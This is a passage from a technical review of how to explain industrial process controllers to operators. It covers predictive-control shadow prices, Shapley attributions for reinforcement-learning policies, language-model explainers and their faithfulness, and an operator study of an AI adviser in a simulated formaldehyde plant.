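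Elnawawi shows how tedious the search can be even in an invented controller with three manipulated and four controlled variables. In the example, a controlled variable that normally sits at its upper limit has dropped. An engineer who traces the links through the gain table, without using knowledge of the process, has to check all seven variables before finding the cause, a clamped lower limit on one of the manipulated variables. In the real cracker, a single variable may have about 30 links. Elnawawi designed a tool that colours the gain table as a heat map and lets users reorder it, so that the relevant links stand out.

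### A worked example

A constructed example with two manipulated variables shows what an explanation can take directly from the optimiser. F and S are the increases in feed and steam from their present values. Each unit of feed earns 10 and each unit of steam costs 2. The controller maximises

10F − 2S

subject to

0.5F + 0.2S ≤ 1 (pressure drop)

−0.3F + 0.6S ≥ 0 (purity change)

More feed or more steam increases the pressure drop across the column, which can rise by only one more unit before reaching its limit. More feed lowers the purity and more steam raises it, and the purity must not fall below its present value.

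Steam costs money and uses up headroom, so the controller adds only as much as the purity limit requires, which is S = 0.5F. The pressure drop is then 0.6F, which reaches 1 at F = 1.67. Steam rises by 0.83 and profit by 15.

The simplest explanation names the active limits, the ones that stop the controller from going further. Here the limits on pressure drop and product purity are both active. The controller stops raising feed at 1.67 because the pressure drop has reached its limit, and it raises steam along with feed to keep the product pure.

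Elnawawi defines a limit's shadow price as the change in the best achievable result per unit change in that limit. It is zero for any limit that isn't active. The table shows what the controller would do if a limit were relaxed by one unit.

| Limit loosened by one unit | Feed | Steam | Profit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure drop | +1.67 | +0.83 | +15 |
| Purity | +0.56 | −1.39 | +8.3 |

Engineers get the feed and steam columns by "partial pivoting", in which they invert the block of gains that links the free manipulated variables to the active limits. The inverted gains describe how the controller responds to a change in its limits, so they are more useful to someone who wants to know why the controller moved than the original gains, which describe how the plant responds to the controller.

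Shadow prices hold only while the same limits remain active. If the pump could deliver at most two more units of feed, the price of 15 would apply until the pressure-drop headroom reached 1.2, and further headroom would be worth nothing. The prices also depend on the units of measurement, so 15 for pressure drop and 8.3 for purity don't show that pressure drop matters more.

An operator may well ask a contrastive question, such as "why not leave the steam alone?" The engineer can answer by fixing the steam and repeating the calculation. With 1.67 more feed and no more steam, the purity would fall by 0.5. If the steam could not change, the purity limit would therefore prevent any increase in feed, and the gain of 15 would be lost.

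The same information can reveal a forgotten clamp. Suppose someone has limited the steam increase to 0.3. Feed can then rise by only 0.6, and the profit is 5.4. The pressure drop, normally at its limit, is now well below it, and the steam limit is active instead. Elnawawi and colleagues recommend comparing the active limits with the usual ones, because a difference like this shows engineers where to look.

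Faulty readings can mislead an operator here, as with the drifting thermometer. At the Burnaby refinery, a soft sensor estimates the light hydrocarbons at the bottom of a column, with a correction from a gas analyser. When the analyser is offline, the operator has to remove the correction by hand. If she forgets, the estimate may eventually reach a limit, and the controller will start moving other variables to keep the estimate within it. The list of active limits would correctly include this one, although the real composition might be far from that limit.

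### When the model changes

An MPC solves its optimisation problem again at every cycle, but its model stays the same until engineers re-identify it by estimating its gains again from new plant data. In a step test, they deliberately change one variable and record the response. According to Elnawawi, they prepare by checking instruments, choosing variables and agreeing with other departments on a time that won't disrupt their work. Plants therefore don't run these tests often. Boder says some commercial tools can automatically repeat part of the test when a model drifts too far, and advises engineers to check that the new gains make physical sense.

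Suppose a new step test raises the estimated effect of feed on pressure drop from 0.5 to 0.7, and the headroom has meanwhile fallen from 1 to 0.9. After the plant approves the new model, the controller increases feed by 1.125 instead of 1.67. The operator wants to know how much of the 0.54 difference comes from the change in headroom and how much from the new model.

As with the column in the first section, an engineer can change one factor at a time, but the answer depends on the order of the changes.

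| Order | Feed | Due to the plant (headroom) | Due to the model (gain) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headroom first | 1.67 → 1.50 → 1.125 | 0.17 | 0.375 |
| Model first | 1.67 → 1.25 → 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.42 |
| Average of both | | 0.15 | 0.40 |

The order of the changes matters because the feed increase is the headroom divided by the sum of the gain and 0.1 (the 0.1 accounts for the steam that each unit of feed requires). With the old gain, losing 0.1 of headroom reduces the feed increase by 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 0.17 units. With the new gain, it reduces it by 0.1 ÷ 0.8, or 0.125 units. The difference of 0.04 results from the two changes together. The calculation assigns it to whichever change the engineer makes first, the plant's or the model's, and both answers are valid.

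Averaging the two orders splits the 0.04 equally. This is the Shapley method again, applied to the changes between two recommendations instead of the inputs to one prediction. The shares still add up to the whole difference, and nobody can change them by choosing a convenient order. But the averages don't match any single calculation the operator could repeat, and four changes would mean averaging 24 orders. The range may be more useful to her here. The new model accounts for 69% of the drop in one order and 77% in the other, so the explanation "mostly the new model" is true in both.

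She still doesn't know whether the new gain is right, but a small test would help. If she raises feed by 0.5 and steam by 0.25, the old model predicts that the pressure drop will rise by 0.30, and the new one predicts 0.40. With today's headroom, a controller using the old model would raise feed by 1.5 and steam by 0.75. If the gain is 0.7, the pressure drop would then rise by 1.2, but there is room for only 0.9.

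### Explanations generated from the controller

Several research groups want to explain MPC moves automatically. *Enhancing Understanding of MPC Control Actions through Explainable AI Approaches* (Pathak, Garg and Srinivasan, 2024) proposes attributing each move to the controller's input variables. It applies the attribution method to the controller itself, because an AI model trained to imitate the controller might lose important information.

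Naagarajan and colleagues argue that standard attribution methods explain a controller's move by the present state, although the reason often lies in the forecast. In their example, a greenhouse controller turns on the heating at 05:30 on a cold morning. LIME, a common attribution method, attributes this to the cold inside and outside. Their method adds that the temperature would otherwise fall to 17.5 °C by 10:30, below the limit of 18 °C.

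Their method uses the optimiser's multipliers, or shadow prices, to find the active limits, then relaxes the most important one and solves the problem again. If the first move changes, that limit was a cause of the move. A map of physical relationships and a statistical search through months of plant history provide background, and a language model, GPT-4o, only turns the evidence into sentences. The multipliers are guaranteed to identify the active limits only for convex problems that meet some further conditions, so the second solution is an important check for nonlinear plants.

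The method checks possible reasons in a fixed order, with safety limits first and economics fourth out of five, and gives the first one that the evidence supports as the main reason. This could mislead in the worked example, where the controller raises feed to make money and the limits determine where it stops. An explanation that gave only the limit would leave out why feed went up at all.

The headline improvement of 53% over LIME comes from the simulated greenhouse, where the explanations scored 0.478 for correctness and LIME scored 0.311. On the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard test problem in chemical engineering, they scored 0.406 to LIME's 0.356, a lead of only 14%. The preprint describes the Tennessee Eastman test as a real operational case, but the dataset it cites contains simulated data. Tuning the thresholds for active limits to that process raised the score to 0.88, so a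 plant would probably have to tune them to its own process before relying on the method.

The correctness score compares each explanation with one written by a person, so it measures fidelity only indirectly and doesn't measure whether operators would make better decisions. Experts rated the explanations an average of 3.43 out of 5 for clarity, 3.21 for trust and 3.08 for usefulness, but they agreed with each other very little. Naagarajan and colleagues leave studies with operators in live plants to future work.

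Ranjan and Kaisare built their testbed for this kind of study. It simulates two reactors and a separator under MPC, with operator screens modelled on those of a real control room, and records every keystroke and mouse click. Researchers can introduce faults and see how people with different levels of skill respond.

### AI advisers for predictive control in 2026

Vendors now sell AI software that answers questions about these controllers. AspenTech, which makes the widely used MPC package DMC3, introduced an adviser for it called AVA in 2022 and announced a broader version in 2026. Chemical Processing's *AI Comes to Advanced Process Control* reports that Dow tested AVA on a couple of DMC3 applications. Brian Ashcraft, a central engineering specialist at Dow, calls the results mixed. Dow's experts asked AVA about a live controller and felt that the answers added little to what they could see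 in the existing viewer and monitoring software.

Dow hasn't given AVA to its operators or less experienced support staff because it costs too much for the value it currently delivers. But Ashcraft also thinks such tools may be most useful to operators and newer engineers, since experienced engineers can often reach the same conclusions faster on their own. The people who tried AVA were therefore those with the least to gain from it, so the trial is a reasonable guide to its value for experts but provides little evidence of its value for operators.

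Ashcraft says that when nobody can explain a controller's advice, "the operator is obligated to turn it off", because the operator's job is to keep the plant safe and running. On this view, a plant is wrong to count every switch-off as a failure of trust. He also worries about operators carrying out a recommendation without knowing the reason for it. A fouled heat exchanger, an instrument that is starting to plug and a change in the feed can all make a unit underperform, and each has different consequences downstream.

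According to AspenTech, AVA answers questions by running what-if simulations and ranking the options, and users can trace each option to the simulation behind it. Heiko Claussen, the company's chief technologist for AI, contrasts this with a language model, which he says would make something up if asked to explain a controller. In the company's demonstration, a user asks about a crude oil unit running below its target of 25,000 barrels a day. AVA takes a snapshot of the controller, simulates changes to one variable after another and ranks the results by how close they come to the target.

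These are a vendor's claims, and the article reports no independent test of them. Still, an answer calculated by solving the problem again, like the one about leaving the steam alone, is much more likely to describe the controller accurately than free text that merely sounds right. But the answer is only as good as the model: a simulation that still used the old gain of 0.5 would recommend too much feed and provide a complete, traceable calculation to support it.

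Dave Strobhar, a human factors engineer who specialises in plant operators, points out that both AI and conventional advanced control can act only on what they measure. He watched two operators deal with equipment failures on the same type of unit. When the belt broke on an air cooler, one of them realised that the controller would respond to the rising temperature by cutting the feed. He adjusted the model to hold the feed steady during the repair, and the unit was back to normal within 20 minutes. The other operator also had a feed cut but could say only that the controller had done it. A list of active limits would have given her somewhere to start looking, but she would still have had to find the broken equipment herself.

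## Reinforcement learning in compressed air and simulated tanks

When a predictive controller raises the feed, engineers can look up the limits that stopped it from going further. A controller trained by reinforcement learning doesn't provide these limits. Training produces a policy, usually a neural network, that turns the current readings directly into an action. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (Brandner and Lucia, 2025) gives two reasons why people usually can't interpret such a policy. The action carries no information about later decisions, and the policy doesn't explicitly account for the plant's limits.

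Designers usually turn a limit into a penalty in the reward. Suppose a controller loses 50 points whenever the pressure exceeds its limit. It learns to avoid most violations, but it may still exceed the limit when doing so earns more than 50 points. The trained network contains only numerical weights, so an engineer can't check which limit was active or look up its shadow price. She has to infer the reasons for an action from the policy's behaviour.

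### A policy for three compressors

In *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control*, Bezold, Wagner and colleagues (2025) applied deep reinforcement learning to the compressed air supply of a tool factory. The factory has three 30 kW compressors, two with variable speed and one that is either on or off, and about 5 m³ of storage in tanks and pipes. They recorded the system every five seconds for about two weeks and used the data to set up a simulation, in which they trained the policy.

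| Element | In the compressed air study |
| --- | --- |
| State | Tank pressure, forecast air demand for the next one to five steps of five seconds, and the present load of each compressor |
| Action | A setpoint for each compressor, which lower-level controllers carry out |
| Reward | Minus the sum of the electricity cost, a pressure penalty and a penalty for switching the fixed-speed compressor too often |

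The pressure penalty is α × max(0, actual pressure ÷ reference pressure − 1), where α sets its weight. With a hypothetical reference of 7.5 bar, the penalty is 0.04α at 7.8 bar and zero at 7.2 bar. Taken literally, this reward would be highest for a policy that never ran a compressor. But the trained policy does raise output at low pressure, so the published formula is probably incomplete, and it doesn't show why the policy learned to do this.

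On one representative day, the policy used about 4% less energy than the factory's installed controller. It kept the average pressure lower and stayed within the upper limit of 8 bar. But the researchers tested it only in simulation, using recorded demand, and left a comparison over many days to future work. The saving is small enough that an error in the simulation could account for part of it.

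### Changing the inputs and measuring the slopes

For their input perturbation test, Bezold and colleagues held the pressure fixed, raised the forecast demand from zero to three times the largest compressor's capacity, and recorded the policy's output. At lower pressures, the output rose with demand. With three compressors, it rose in steps, much as a plant starts one machine after another. This test could reveal a policy whose output falls or jumps erratically as demand rises.

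The five fixed pressures ranged from 7.9 to 8.3 bar. Only one was below the 8 bar limit, so the curves don't show how the policy responds when pressure has fallen well below normal.

Their sensitivity test measures how much the output changes for a very small change in each input. The researchers calculated these slopes at 800 random states and averaged their absolute values. Pressure had the most influence, usually followed by the first demand value in the forecast, while the compressors' current loads had little. An engineer could use this test to check whether a policy relies on an input that should be irrelevant. But because the test ignores the slopes' signs, a policy that dangerously raised output at high pressure would score the same as one that lowered it.

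### Dividing the output with Shapley values

The third test used SHAP, a widely used software method for estimating Shapley values. The value for input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [|C|! (n − |C| − 1)! ÷ n!] × [v(C with i) − v(C)]

In this formula, n is the number of inputs, C is a set of inputs that doesn't include *i*, and v(C) is the output when only the inputs in C are known. The sum runs over every such set. The fraction with the factorials weights each set so that the result is an average over all possible orders of the inputs, as in the earlier example of the feed increase.

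In a constructed example, a policy sets total compressor output from pressure and demand. The output is 50 when neither input is known, 60 when only pressure is known, 54 when only demand is known and 70 when both are known.

| Order | Pressure adds | Demand adds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pressure first | 60 − 50 = 10 | 70 − 60 = 10 |
| Demand first | 70 − 54 = 16 | 54 − 50 = 4 |
| Average | 13 | 7 |

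The two values add up to 20, the difference between 50 and 70. Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, set out four conditions that only this way of dividing the total meets. The shares must add up to the total, inputs with identical effects must get equal shares, an input with no effect must get zero, and the shares for a mixture of two policies must be the same mixture of each policy's shares.

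Pressure alone adds 10 units and demand alone adds 4, so the other 6 of the 20 are a joint effect. The method again splits the joint effect equally, which gives 13 for pressure and 7 for demand. An operator who sees only these two totals can't tell that they include a joint effect.

### The choice of baseline

A policy needs a value for every input, so SHAP usually replaces unknown inputs with values from a set of background states and averages the outputs. That average is the baseline, 50 in the example, and a different background gives a different explanation.

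Suppose the pressure is 7.4 bar and the policy raises output when pressure is low. The attribution shows this reading pushing output up if the background data average 7.6 bar, but down if they average 7.2 bar. Both results are correct because each is relative to a different baseline. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a case in which two baselines, used with a related method, gave opposite signs for most inputs. The paper treats this as a fault only if researchers omit their baseline or present the result as the one true attribution.

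Bezold and colleagues used 1,024 randomly sampled states as the background, so their values compare a situation with a random mixture of pressures, demands and loads. An operator would probably find it more useful to compare the situation with the same hour on a normal working day.

### Sensors that move together

Correlated inputs cause a harder problem. Suppose two gauges on the same tank always show the same value, and the policy uses only gauge A. Its output is 50 without a reading from that gauge and 60 with today's reading.

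The software can fill in an unknown gauge reading with values that normally occur alongside the known one. Gauge B's reading then determines A's, so either reading alone raises the output to 60, and each gauge gets 5 units of credit even though the policy never uses B. Alternatively, the software can fill in the unknown reading independently of the known one, which gives A all 10 units and B none. But this method gives the policy impossible combinations, such as 7.9 bar on one gauge and 7.1 on the other. If the policy did use both gauges, its responses to these combinations could be meaningless, because training never covered them.

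Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, show that filling in inputs independently can produce incorrect explanations. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) argues that the choice of method depends on whether the explanation should describe the model or the correlations in the data. An operator deciding which gauge to have checked needs the method that describes the model, because a fault in gauge B can't affect the policy. An engineer who wants to know what information the policy depends on may prefer the other method.

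At the factory, a sudden rise in demand lowers the pressure and then raises the compressors' loads, so the real inputs are strongly related. A random sample can combine these inputs in ways that rarely or never occur in practice.

### SHAP on the compressors

The SHAP results broadly matched those of the sensitivity test. Across 120 random test states, pressure mattered most and the first forecast value usually came second. SHAP also shows the direction of each effect, which the sensitivity test does not. Low pressure and high forecast demand both raised output. Bezold and colleagues found the same pattern in nine single decisions that combined minimum, normal and maximum pressure with forecasts of 0%, 50% and 100%.

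The compressors' own loads appeared to matter little. The researchers suggest that the policy may prioritize pressure and demand, or that the choice of compressor had little effect on efficiency in this plant. Another possible reason is that they applied SHAP to the sum of all the setpoints. If a reading made the policy move 10 units of load from one compressor to another, the sum wouldn't change and the reading would get no credit. An operator who asked why the policy had started compressor 3 would need a separate attribution for that machine.

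The researchers also plotted SHAP values over time, once while demand varied at constant pressure and once while pressure varied at constant demand. They call these closed-loop trajectories, but in a real closed loop the compressors would change the pressure. The plots show how the policy responds to prescribed inputs, not whether the policy and the tank would be stable together.

In their most instructive test, the researchers applied SHAP to a policy after only five rounds of training. SHAP ranked the load of one compressor as the most important input, ahead of pressure. Bezold and colleagues conclude that attributions are informative only once a policy is reasonably good. But the odd ranking may well have accurately described a bad policy, and if so, it revealed a problem that an engineer would want to know about before a release.

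No operators took part in any of the reported tests, so the study provides evidence about the policy but not about whether the charts would help someone in a control room.

Attributing an action to its inputs also doesn't explain the action's result. Beechey and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that turns right because of a road sign, when both routes to its destination are equally long. The sign explains the turn but has no effect on the distance travelled. They found that earlier applications of Shapley values to reinforcement learning didn't explain outcomes. In the factory, SHAP can show that low pressure led the policy to raise output, but not what the pressure will be in two minutes.

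### Questions about a simulated tank system

In *TalkToAgent*, Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) built a system that answers both kinds of question in ordinary language. They tested it on a standard simulated process in which two pumps feed four connected tanks. The policy sets the pump voltages to keep the levels in the two lower tanks at their setpoints. Each pump affects both lower tanks, so correcting one level can disturb the other.

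A coordinating language model receives the question, a description of the process and a list of explanation tools. It picks a tool and fills in the details, such as the time and the pump. Ordinary software then runs the tool, and a second instance of the language model writes a short description of the resulting charts. For a question about which reading mattered most, the tool is a version of SHAP. For a question about what the policy's actions are meant to achieve, the tool simulates the future and splits the expected reward into parts, one for each tank level and one for abrupt pump changes.

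For "what if" and "why not" questions, the system simulates an alternative from a chosen moment and compares it with the original run.

| The operator asks about | What the system simulates |
| --- | --- |
| A particular setting, such as pump 1 at 2.5 volts | That voltage, held for the chosen period |
| A style of control, such as "more conservative" | A smoothed version of the policy's moves |
| A different controller, such as an on-off rule | A new rule, which a language model writes as code |

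In the published examples, the alternative runs from 4,000 to 4,200 seconds, and then the policy takes over again. When the researchers asked why pump 1 shouldn't run at 2.5 volts and pump 2 at 7.5, the level in one lower tank rose above its setpoint in the simulation and the level in the other fell below.

To make control more conservative, the system closes only a fraction α of the gap between its last move and the policy's original one at each step. If the policy had raised a pump from 4 to 6 volts and α is 0.3, the voltage goes to 4.6, then 5.02, then 5.31. The formula smooths the moves from the original run, so the result isn't quite what a cautious controller would do, because such a controller would also react to the new tank levels.

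The system scores each alternative with the reward that the policy was trained to maximise, so the policy's own choice will usually score highest. An operator who wants to spare a worn pump might sensibly prefer a lower-scoring run, so she needs to see the predicted levels and voltages as well as the reward.

### Accuracy and failures

GPT-4.1 chose the correct type of tool for 97.5% of 90 test questions when its instructions included a few worked examples, and for 96.6% when they only described the tools. It filled in the tools' details correctly every time. The smallest model tested scored 88.7% with the examples and 85.0% without them. Most mistakes involved questions about styles of control, including some that fitted more than one tool, such as a request to keep the same action.

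These figures measure whether the system ran the right analysis, not whether its answer was true or useful. The researchers also generated the test questions themselves, and an operator may phrase questions less clearly during a process upset.

Writing new control rules was the least reliable step. Some of the code crashed, and some ran but did the wrong thing. In one case the user wanted a pump at full power whenever a tank fell below a certain level, and the code didn't do this consistently. A language model acting as evaluator caught the error, and another suggested a correction. This checking and correcting greatly reduced the number of failures over ten requests, each repeated seven times. But the researchers don't report how many wrong rules the evaluator, itself a language model, let through.

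Kim and colleagues also found a mistake in their SHAP code after producing some of the explanations. Correcting it changed the values slightly but not the conclusions. Still, the language model had described the faulty chart as fluently as a correct one.

An answer can also omit what the operator most wants to know. One question was whether the opposite pump moves would prevent a tank level from briefly moving in the wrong direction. The researchers report in the main text that these moves reduced the effect in that tank at first, but made it worse in the other tank and worsened control overall. The answer printed in the supplement leaves out the improvement and describes the opposite moves as making the effect worse. An operator who relied on it would reject the idea partly for the wrong reason.

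The researchers judged the explanations themselves. As in the compressed air study, they report no trial with operators.

### Checking the explanation against the policy

Kim, Mun and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI*, measured how misleading fluent explanations can be. They trained three policies to play a survival game and asked language models to explain the policies' decisions. To score faithfulness, an evaluator model derived five predictions from each explanation, such as what the policy would do if it had no iron, and the researchers ran the policy to see how many came true. A plain language model scored 0.99 for fluency and 0.14 for faithfulness.

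The method breaks a draft explanation into separate claims and tests the doubtful ones by changing the inputs and running the policy again. For example, if a draft claims that compressor output rose because pressure was low, the software sets the pressure to normal and checks whether the output changes. These tests raised faithfulness to 0.46, compared with 0.20 for the best alternative. Having the language model review its draft without such tests gave 0.18.

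Even with the best method, which scored 0.46, more than half of the evaluator's predictions failed. The score isn't the share of statements that were true, because it depends on which predictions the evaluator chose to make. Game policies may be harder to explain than a policy for four tanks, but plants that use language models for explanations should still adopt this kind of test, since rerunning a policy usually takes very little time.

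Fidelity tests vary with the type of explanation. *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a common test for attributions, which removes the inputs identified as critical and measures how much the policy's performance drops. Removing the inputs identified as unimportant should make little difference. As with SHAP, the result depends on what replaces the removed inputs, since a policy may fail only because the substitutes are unrealistic.

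If the explanation is a simpler policy that imitates the network, such as a set of rules, *ReShap* (2026) defines fidelity as the share of states in which both choose the same action. A rule set that matched the network in 9,900 normal states but in none of 100 upsets would have 99% fidelity, yet it wouldn't show operators what the network does in an upset. In tests of another method, *xSRL* (2024), the fidelity of explanations for one agent's actions fell to 42.8% when the agent was under attack. Equipment failures differ from attacks, but both can take a policy into states where its explanation no longer fits.

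### What helps an operator who must decide now

Suppose an adviser that uses a learned policy proposes starting another compressor. The tank is at 7.1 bar, and the factory's machines need at least 6.8. An attribution might assign 13 units of the extra output to low pressure and 7 to forecast demand. A simulation might show the pressure falling to 6.5 bar within three minutes without the extra compressor, and holding at 7.2 bar with it.

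The simulation is more useful for the immediate decision because it predicts what will happen if she refuses. She can also check it soon, because the prediction is wrong if the pressure stays at 7.1 bar. The attribution is more useful if she suspects the inputs. If she knows that the demand forecast missed a cancelled shift, she can see from those 7 units that the recommendation is partly based on a mistake.

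A third option is to find the smallest change in the readings that would have changed the action. For example, the policy would have left the compressor off if the pressure had been 7.3 bar. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Decisions in Self-adaptive Systems* (2026) cites user studies in which such explanations improved people's understanding and helped them make decisions. According to the paper, researchers had so far applied these explanations to reinforcement learning only in simple settings such as grid worlds and Atari games.

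As with predictive controllers, the predicted consequences are only as accurate as the model that produces them. If engineers trained the policy in the same simulator, and that simulator ignores a leak in the pipes, the policy will learn to supply too little air and the simulator will predict that the pressure will hold. A display should therefore also show how well earlier predictions matched the measured pressure.

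If the compressor policy issues new setpoints every few seconds, it has to run in closed loop. The operator may then need a record of its performance and a warning when conditions become unusual more than an explanation of each move.

### Policies that people can read

Some researchers avoid the problem by making the policy itself readable. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) covers more than 250 papers and distinguishes policies that people can interpret directly, such as rules or equations, from explanations added after training.

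Brandner and Lucia started from the recipes that plants already use for batch processes. Their recipe for a simulated polymerisation reactor has three phases and 14 adjustable numbers, such as how fast to increase the feed and which temperature to hold. A neural network chooses the numbers, and ordinary controllers carry out the steps. An operator can read the plan for the current phase and compare its values with those she would have chosen, but she can't see why the network chose them.

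The recipe also made learning easier. Of 288 policies trained to control the reactor directly, only 58 finished all 50 test batches, and the best of these broke a limit in 1.54% of states. The best recipe-based policies broke no limits and finished batches on average over an hour faster than a fixed recipe with reasonable settings. These results come from a simulation, and the researchers plan to test the method in a real plant.

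Other methods convert a trained network into a decision tree, whose branches a person can follow. Ringer and Tokic (2026), in *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, shorten such trees and run the policy again after each cut to see whether performance suffers. If the tree then controls the plant, the explanation is exact because the tree is the controller, but it may control less smoothly than the network. In *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026), a tree balanced a pole less steadily than the network did because it switched between a few fixed forces. On a compressor, such switching could cause extra wear.

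### Whether a plausible explanation shows that a policy is safe

Bezold and colleagues argue that their SHAP results confirm that the policy is physically plausible and operationally safe. The results do support plausibility, and they rule out some serious faults in the tested states, such as raising output at maximum pressure. A policy that failed these tests shouldn't be used in a plant.

These tests are not enough to establish safety, because accidents tend to start in unusual states. If dangerous behaviour occurred in 0.1% of the states the researchers sampled from, a test of 120 random states would miss it 89% of the time. The sensitivity test, which used 800 states, would miss it 45% of the time, and even if it included one such state, the average would not reveal it.

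A policy that raises output when pressure falls looks sensible on a SHAP chart, but the pressure will still collapse if the policy reacts too weakly or too late to a burst pipe or a failed compressor. To check for this, engineers have to run the policy and the plant model together through such events and count how often the pressure leaves its limits.

Bezold and colleagues conclude that the policy is operationally safe and suitable for deployment. In their introduction, which better reflects what they tested, they are more cautious and call for further research on rare and adversarial scenarios before anyone fully endorses the policy for safety-critical systems.

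Counting violations gives more direct evidence. Brandner and Lucia's policy completed 50 simulated batches without a violation, but its true violation rate could still be as high as about 6% of batches at 95% confidence. That figure applies only to batches like those tested. If none of the 50 included a pump failure, they provide no evidence about how the policy would handle one.

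## Decision support in a simulated formaldehyde plant

Unlike the studies of compressors and tanks, a study by researchers at Politecnico di Torino, Technological University Dublin and partner organisations had people use the adviser, in a simulated control room for a formaldehyde plant. The adviser gets its exact settings from reinforcement learning, but a second model that people can read identifies the problem and what to do about it.

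### The plant and its faults

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) describes a simulated plant that produces 10,000 kg of 30% formaldehyde solution an hour from methanol and air. The plant has six sections (tank, methanol, compressor, heat recovery, reactor and absorber) and 80 alarms, some of them nuisance alarms that need no response. Each participant faced three faults.

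| Scenario | What fails | What the participant has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (easy) | Automatic control of the tank pressure | Set the nitrogen flow by hand |
| 2 (medium) | The main nitrogen supply | Switch to a backup that takes two minutes to start, and slow the pump meanwhile |
| 3 (hard) | Temperature control in the heat recovery section | Call the supervisor, then keep the reactor from overheating during a flood of alarms while a colleague makes repairs on site |

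Nitrogen fills the space above the methanol in the tank. If the pump keeps drawing methanol out and no nitrogen replaces it, the pressure falls. Air can then get in and form a flammable mixture, and in the worst case the tank collapses inwards.

### A diagram that ranks actions

The readable model is a dynamic influence diagram, a network whose nodes represent uncertain quantities (such as the tank pressure), decisions (such as the nitrogen setpoint) and the costs of possible outcomes. Probability tables describe how each uncertain quantity depends on the nodes that lead to it. The diagram is dynamic because the researchers repeated it for ten one-minute steps, so it forecasts the next ten minutes. Two of the researchers worked for Hugin Expert, the company whose software runs the model.

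They built the diagram from expert knowledge, mostly the plant's physical equations. For the tank pressure they used the gas law:

pressure = nitrogen mass × 8,314 × 298 ÷ (28 × gas volume)

If the pump removes enough methanol to enlarge the gas volume by 2% and no nitrogen enters, the pressure falls by about 2%, from 101,300 to 99,300 pascals. An engineer can check this link without knowing any machine learning. She might also notice that Mietkiewicz and colleagues mislabel nitrogen's molecular mass, 28, as methanol's, though their formula is correct.

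To find a fault, the software looks for readings that rarely occur together. It computes

conflict = log [P(e₁) × P(e₂) × … ÷ P(e₁, e₂, …)]

where e₁, e₂ and so on are the readings. A positive value means that they occur together less often than unrelated readings would. With invented numbers, suppose the nitrogen controller is in automatic mode 90% of the time and the flow is low 5% of the time, but both are true only 0.1% of the time. The conflict is log (0.045 ÷ 0.001), or 3.8. Now add the hypothesis that the control valve has failed. This is true 0.1% of the time, and all three things are true together 0.09% of the time. The value drops to −3.0. A failed valve resolves the conflict, so the software reports it as the fault.

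The software then ranks the possible actions by expected utility:

EU(a) = Σ U(a, h) × P(h | readings, a)

The sum runs over the possible outcomes h of action a, where U is the value of each outcome and P is its probability. The researchers put the cost of a tank explosion at about $1 million. If the risk of a loss that large were 10% in automatic mode and 0.5% under manual control with more nitrogen, the expected costs would be $100,000 and $5,000, and the software would recommend manual control.

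The diagram can recommend only a range for a setpoint, because finer divisions would make its tables too large to compute in time. A reinforcement learning policy trained for the fault then proposes an exact value. The operator sees that value if it lies within the diagram's range, and otherwise sees only the range.

### What the operator can read

In the first scenario, the nitrogen flow is low although the controller is in automatic mode, which normally keeps it at about 4 m³/h. The diagram identifies a failed control valve and recommends manual mode with a flow of 4 to 7 m³/h. The learned policy narrows this to 5.6 m³/h. A suggestion box on the operator's support screen shows the fault, its possible consequences and the steps to take, including this flow. The rest of the screen shows the alarm list, the full procedures and a production graph.

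The diagnosis works well as an explanation. "The flow is low in automatic mode, so the valve has probably failed" is a reason a colleague might give, and it also describes what the software computed. The diagram could also forecast the pressure if the operator does nothing, though the researchers only suggest such a display as an improvement. But nothing explains why 5.6 is better than 4.5. The range check limits how wrong the learned value can be, but it doesn't give a reason for that value.

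A readable diagnosis can also be wrong. In the second scenario, the nitrogen supply fails, but the diagram first shows a failed control valve again because the two faults look the same at that point. Ten seconds later, when the flow still hasn't recovered, it shows the nitrogen failure.

The method is slow to extend because someone has to write all of this down. For the third scenario, the researchers considered it infeasible to model the whole process, so they built a smaller diagram for that one fault. They hope to refine the tables with plant data later. An engineer could then compare the old and new tables entry by entry, and she would learn far more from this than from comparing the weights of two neural networks.

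### Four groups

The full experiment had 92 volunteers, with an average age of 25. Most were master's students in chemical engineering at Politecnico di Torino, and a few were staff. They trained for an hour and then spent about an hour on the three scenarios. *Managing the unexpected* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2025) compares them in four groups of 23.

| Group | Alarms | Procedures | AI adviser |
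| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Not prioritised | On paper | No |
| 2 | Prioritised | On paper | No |
| 3 | Prioritised | On screen | No |
| 4 | Prioritised | On screen | Yes |

Groups 3 and 4 had the same alarms and procedures, so comparing them shows what the adviser added. Mietkiewicz and colleagues and *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support* (Abbas, Amazu and colleagues, 2024) report only on these two groups. Both papers list groups of 23 and 25, which add up to 48, but Abbas and colleagues give the total as 47, and the performance figures cover 21 people in each group.

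### Faster action in the easier scenarios

The table gives the averages from Mietkiewicz and colleagues. Reaction time ends when the participant switches the faulty controller to manual. Response time ends when the participant sets the right nitrogen flow in scenario 1 or switches to the backup supply in scenario 2. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the adviser had no effect.

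| Measure | Without adviser | With adviser | p |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scenario 1, reaction | 276 s | 107 s | below 0.01 |
| Scenario 1, response | 339 s | 259 s | 0.07 |
| Scenario 2, reaction | 267 s | 63 s | below 0.01 |
| Scenario 2, response | 361 s | 155 s | below 0.01 |
| Scenario 3, reaction | 190 s | 117 s | 0.14 |
| Scenario 3, response | 788 s | 680 s | 0.08 |

In the first two scenarios, the adviser group acted much sooner and had fewer alarms. In the second, the consequences for the plant were also better (p = 0.004). The adviser could warn of a fault before any alarm sounded, which probably explains much of the difference. The other group had to wait for the alarm and then find the right procedure.

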